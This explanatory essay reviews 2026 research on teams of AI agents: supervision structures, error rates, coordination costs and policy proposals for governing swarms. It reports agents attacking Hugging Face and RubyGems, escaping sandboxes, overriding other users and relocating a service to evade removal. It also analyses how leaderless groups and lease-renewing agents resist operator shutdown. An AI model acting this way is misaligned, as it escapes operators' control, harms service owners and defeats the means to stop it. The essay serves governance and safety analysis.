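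The last column estimates, from the agents' transcripts, how much extra work errors caused. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for one agent, so the column does not mean that they failed 17 times as often. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency, this kind of error amplification no longer had a clear effect on success.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the same figures and gives a simple model of why checking helps. Suppose ten agents each have a 5% chance of making an error, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. Without checks, the result is wrong about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). If a central agent catches three quarters of the errors, that falls to about 12%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the checker is equally likely to catch each one. A checker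 running on the same AI model as the workers may miss the errors they tend to make.

### Where supervision helps and where it gets in the way

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On financial research, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time, a central team 63.1% and a peer-to-peer team 60.9%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, but a central team 28.2% and an independent team 17.0%.

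Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the work divides. In financial research, three agents could separately study the news, a company's filings and its operations, and an orchestrator then combined their findings. To make an object in Minecraft, a single agent only had to look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the object. The central team used three agents, but only one had a necessary job. Of the other two, one was assigned to research the recipe and the other to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

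Central supervision also did badly on command-line tasks, lowering success from 34.4% to 27.8%. Independent teams scored 35.0%, but each model attempted only 20 of these tasks per arrangement, so this small gain is weak evidence that independent teams do better.

Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. This rule held in 94% of the 16 combinations of model and task set they checked. However, the statistical term used to test the rule, which combines a single agent's score with the number of agents, was no longer significant once they accounted for having only six task sets. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact threshold may have changed.

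Later results vary just as much from task to task. *MAC-Bench* (2026) compares four multi-agent systems with a single agent on 48 tasks. One of them, Meta-Team, did better than the single agent on 15 tasks, worse on 13 and the same on 20. It scored two points higher on average, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +10. Another, Superagent, did better on only two tasks and worse on 15.

The work of coordination also grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts about 69 turns per task for six agents and 157 for ten. If the agents share a fixed budget, each soon has little left for its own reasoning. This limit need not apply when every agent has its own budget, as in the group of 1,024 agents that rebuilt a document converter.

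Supervision has a clearer advantage when agents compete for something. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of people who shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and larger teams sometimes stalled. Appointing a team leader and stating priorities improved results when agents shared a budget. For food orders, stopping agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than simply trying again.

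ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents shared a queue for computing jobs but had no way to coordinate. They all arrived at the same solution, a program that requested a place in the queue about 30 times a second. The system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A limit on how often each agent could ask would have reduced the agents' freedom, but they would probably have got more work done.

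Giving an agent a title does not make it a useful supervisor. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, appointing one agent "CEO" made little difference, and all the games were poor. A leader is more useful when somebody has to decide who gets a limited resource.

An orchestrator also does not have to be the most capable agent. On web searches, Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator outperformed teams with the opposite arrangement in all three model families. An operator might therefore put an older, better understood model in charge of stronger ones. But with OpenAI's and Google's models, these mixed teams did worse than teams in which every agent was strong. The experiment also did not test whether a weak orchestrator would notice misbehaving subagents.

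### Why resilient groups are hard to shut down

Developers have good reasons to avoid depending on one orchestrator. In a robot experiment reported in *DynaHMRC* (2026), a central planner misjudged how much of a job was finished and left every robot idle. Teams without a central planner kept working well as the number of robots grew, while the centrally planned teams got worse. But agents in peer-to-peer groups can get stuck waiting for one another, according to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026). The same paper reports that in central groups, the orchestrator's standard for checking work can gradually drift from what the workers are doing.

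A group of agents needs two abilities to survive the loss of any member: it must be able to notice the loss, and other members must be able to take over the lost member's work. These abilities also help the group survive an attempt to shut it down. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, writes that swarms are hard to kill because there is "no head to cut off".

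Suppose an operator's stop command has a 99% chance of reaching each agent, independently of the others. If the agents depend on an orchestrator and stop when it does, the operator has at least a 99% chance of stopping the group. If any surviving agent can restart the work, the operator has to reach them all. With 100 agents, the chance of reaching them all in one attempt is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 agents, it is about 1 in 23,000.

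A partial solution is to make a group resistant to accidents but dependent on something the operator controls, such as leases that its agents need to keep running. If a lease lasts ten minutes and the operator's system renews it every minute, the group can work through a nine-minute failure of the system, and it stops within ten minutes once the operator refuses to renew. A one-hour lease would protect the work from longer failures, but the agents could run for up to an hour after the operator decided to stop them. Running the renewal system on several machines makes long failures rarer, so the operator can choose a shorter lease.

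Leases work only if agents cannot renew their own or keep operating without them. An agent that treats the loss of its lease as a fault to repair would defeat the arrangement. In the replication test where a process kept removing copies of a service, the successful agents did something similar by moving the service to where the process could not reach it.

*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) argues that researchers should compare central and peer-to-peer teams while members drop out and networks fail, because real systems cannot avoid either. Such tests should also measure how quickly an operator can stop each team, because otherwise the teams hardest to shut down will score best.

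Morris points out that a few compromised members can mislead the rest of a leaderless group. He thinks the agents that attacked Hugging Face were more like a tribe than a swarm, because they developed shared norms, made sacrifices for the group and set up practices that later members could continue. If he is right, removing members would do less damage to such a group than to a simple swarm, as long as its written records survived.

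### Fewer agents or slower progress

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. He thinks agents need a person in the loop to behave well, and that this is possible only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". Besides the attack on Hugging Face, he lists several other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including one at RubyGems, a site for sharing code. A limit on numbers is simple and does not require predicting what a group will do.

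Davenport also presents the main reply to his proposal. A Google DeepMind paper agrees that shared resources are hard to govern unless somebody can easily monitor their use, but it expects agents to monitor one another. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make this work. Davenport concludes that people must do the monitoring and that the groups must therefore be small.

A limit of ten agents would rule out a lot of useful work, including the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and the translation of Bun, where tests did most of the checking. Developers could partly get around it by giving each agent more computation. The law would also need to define a group. OpenAI meant each of its agents to work alone, so a rule covering only deliberate teams would not have applied to the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

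Others want to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Davenport himself had called for this seven months earlier, and he describes the calls for "pacing the frontier" as "a loud chorus". Research on groups of agents supports part of their case. If more skilled agents can sustain themselves in smaller groups, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model, each new AI model could make earlier safety tests out of date. Slower releases would leave time to repeat the tests.

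The time gained by slowing progress would be useful only if developers spent it on the problems that arise in groups of agents. According to ZenML, Anthropic found nothing to suggest that coordination failures will disappear as models become more capable. Slower progress would also delay real benefits, since more capable models did better overall in Kim and colleagues' tests. And it would do nothing about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, or about today's agents, which are capable enough to have attacked Hugging Face.

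### Better surroundings and better conduct

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) want people to put as much effort into the conditions and incentives that agents share as into the agents themselves. In their example, a hundred fishing boats receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a catch. If nobody punishes the ten, more captains may ignore the next warning. Similarly, well-behaved agents could lose out to agents with fewer scruples, and making each agent safe would not prevent this.

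Bariach and Law draw on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people escape constant conflict by submitting to a common power. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) doubts that agents will have a single ruler. He expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers powers to be divided among different institutions, as in markets. He also asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents could reach someone with the authority to put it right.

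Changing the environment has a practical advantage, because one rule on a shared service applies to every agent that uses it, whichever company built the agent. But someone has to own the environment and want to enforce the rule. Agents on hijacked computers would have no such owner overseeing them. Even a willing owner can fail, as OpenAI did when its first repairs left agents new ways to exchange messages.

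In *How to control an agent swarm*, Krishnan (2026) looks at how agents treat one another and proposes whistleblowing and "civic reminders". He attributes the attack on Hugging Face to missing guardrails and to models that other agents can easily persuade and that tend to seek rewards in unapproved ways. In OpenAI's tests, its usual harness and instructions made such attacks far rarer, but Krishnan notes that this does not show whether the agents would still have been inclined to attack.

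Reporting by agents could help because they see far more of one another's work than people do, and one report may be enough. If each of the 700 attackers had had an independent 0.5% chance of alerting a person, there would have been a 97% chance of at least one alert, yet none alerted anyone. Their chances were not independent, because agents running on the same model tend to make the same choice. Operators could easily give agents a channel for reports, but they would then have to deal with mistaken reports and with agents that used reports to get rivals stopped.

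### Working with people, or without predictability

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should stop measuring progress by how independent agents are and build systems in which people and agents work together. People would supply missing information, correct mistakes and take over when the stakes are high. The paper points out that agents still invent facts and misread vague requests, and that involving a person makes it clearer who is responsible when something goes wrong.

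They also concede that their approach has drawbacks that researchers rarely measure. Most evaluations record the agent's accuracy but not how much time people spent helping it. People also differ in the feedback they give, and the simulated users that researchers often substitute for them do not reproduce this variety. Scale is a larger difficulty, because in a large group, a person who is formally responsible for every decision but has time to examine only a few would take the blame without much control. The proposal therefore suits small groups and serious decisions better than large groups doing routine work.

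Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025), in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, take almost the opposite view of control, although they are writing about simulated societies. They call unpredictability "a feature to be embraced", because a simulation with fixed tasks and rules cannot show how agents form coalitions, change their values or invent new institutions. They think even failures such as lost memories can be worth studying, because these failures expose assumptions the designers did not know they had made.

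Researchers who want to learn how groups behave need to allow some surprises, but that doesn't justify accepting surprises from agents that deploy software or handle money. A simulation can also give agents great freedom inside it while strictly limiting their access to anything outside, as long as the limits hold. OpenAI also ran its evaluation in sandboxes, and the surprises included agents finding ways out.
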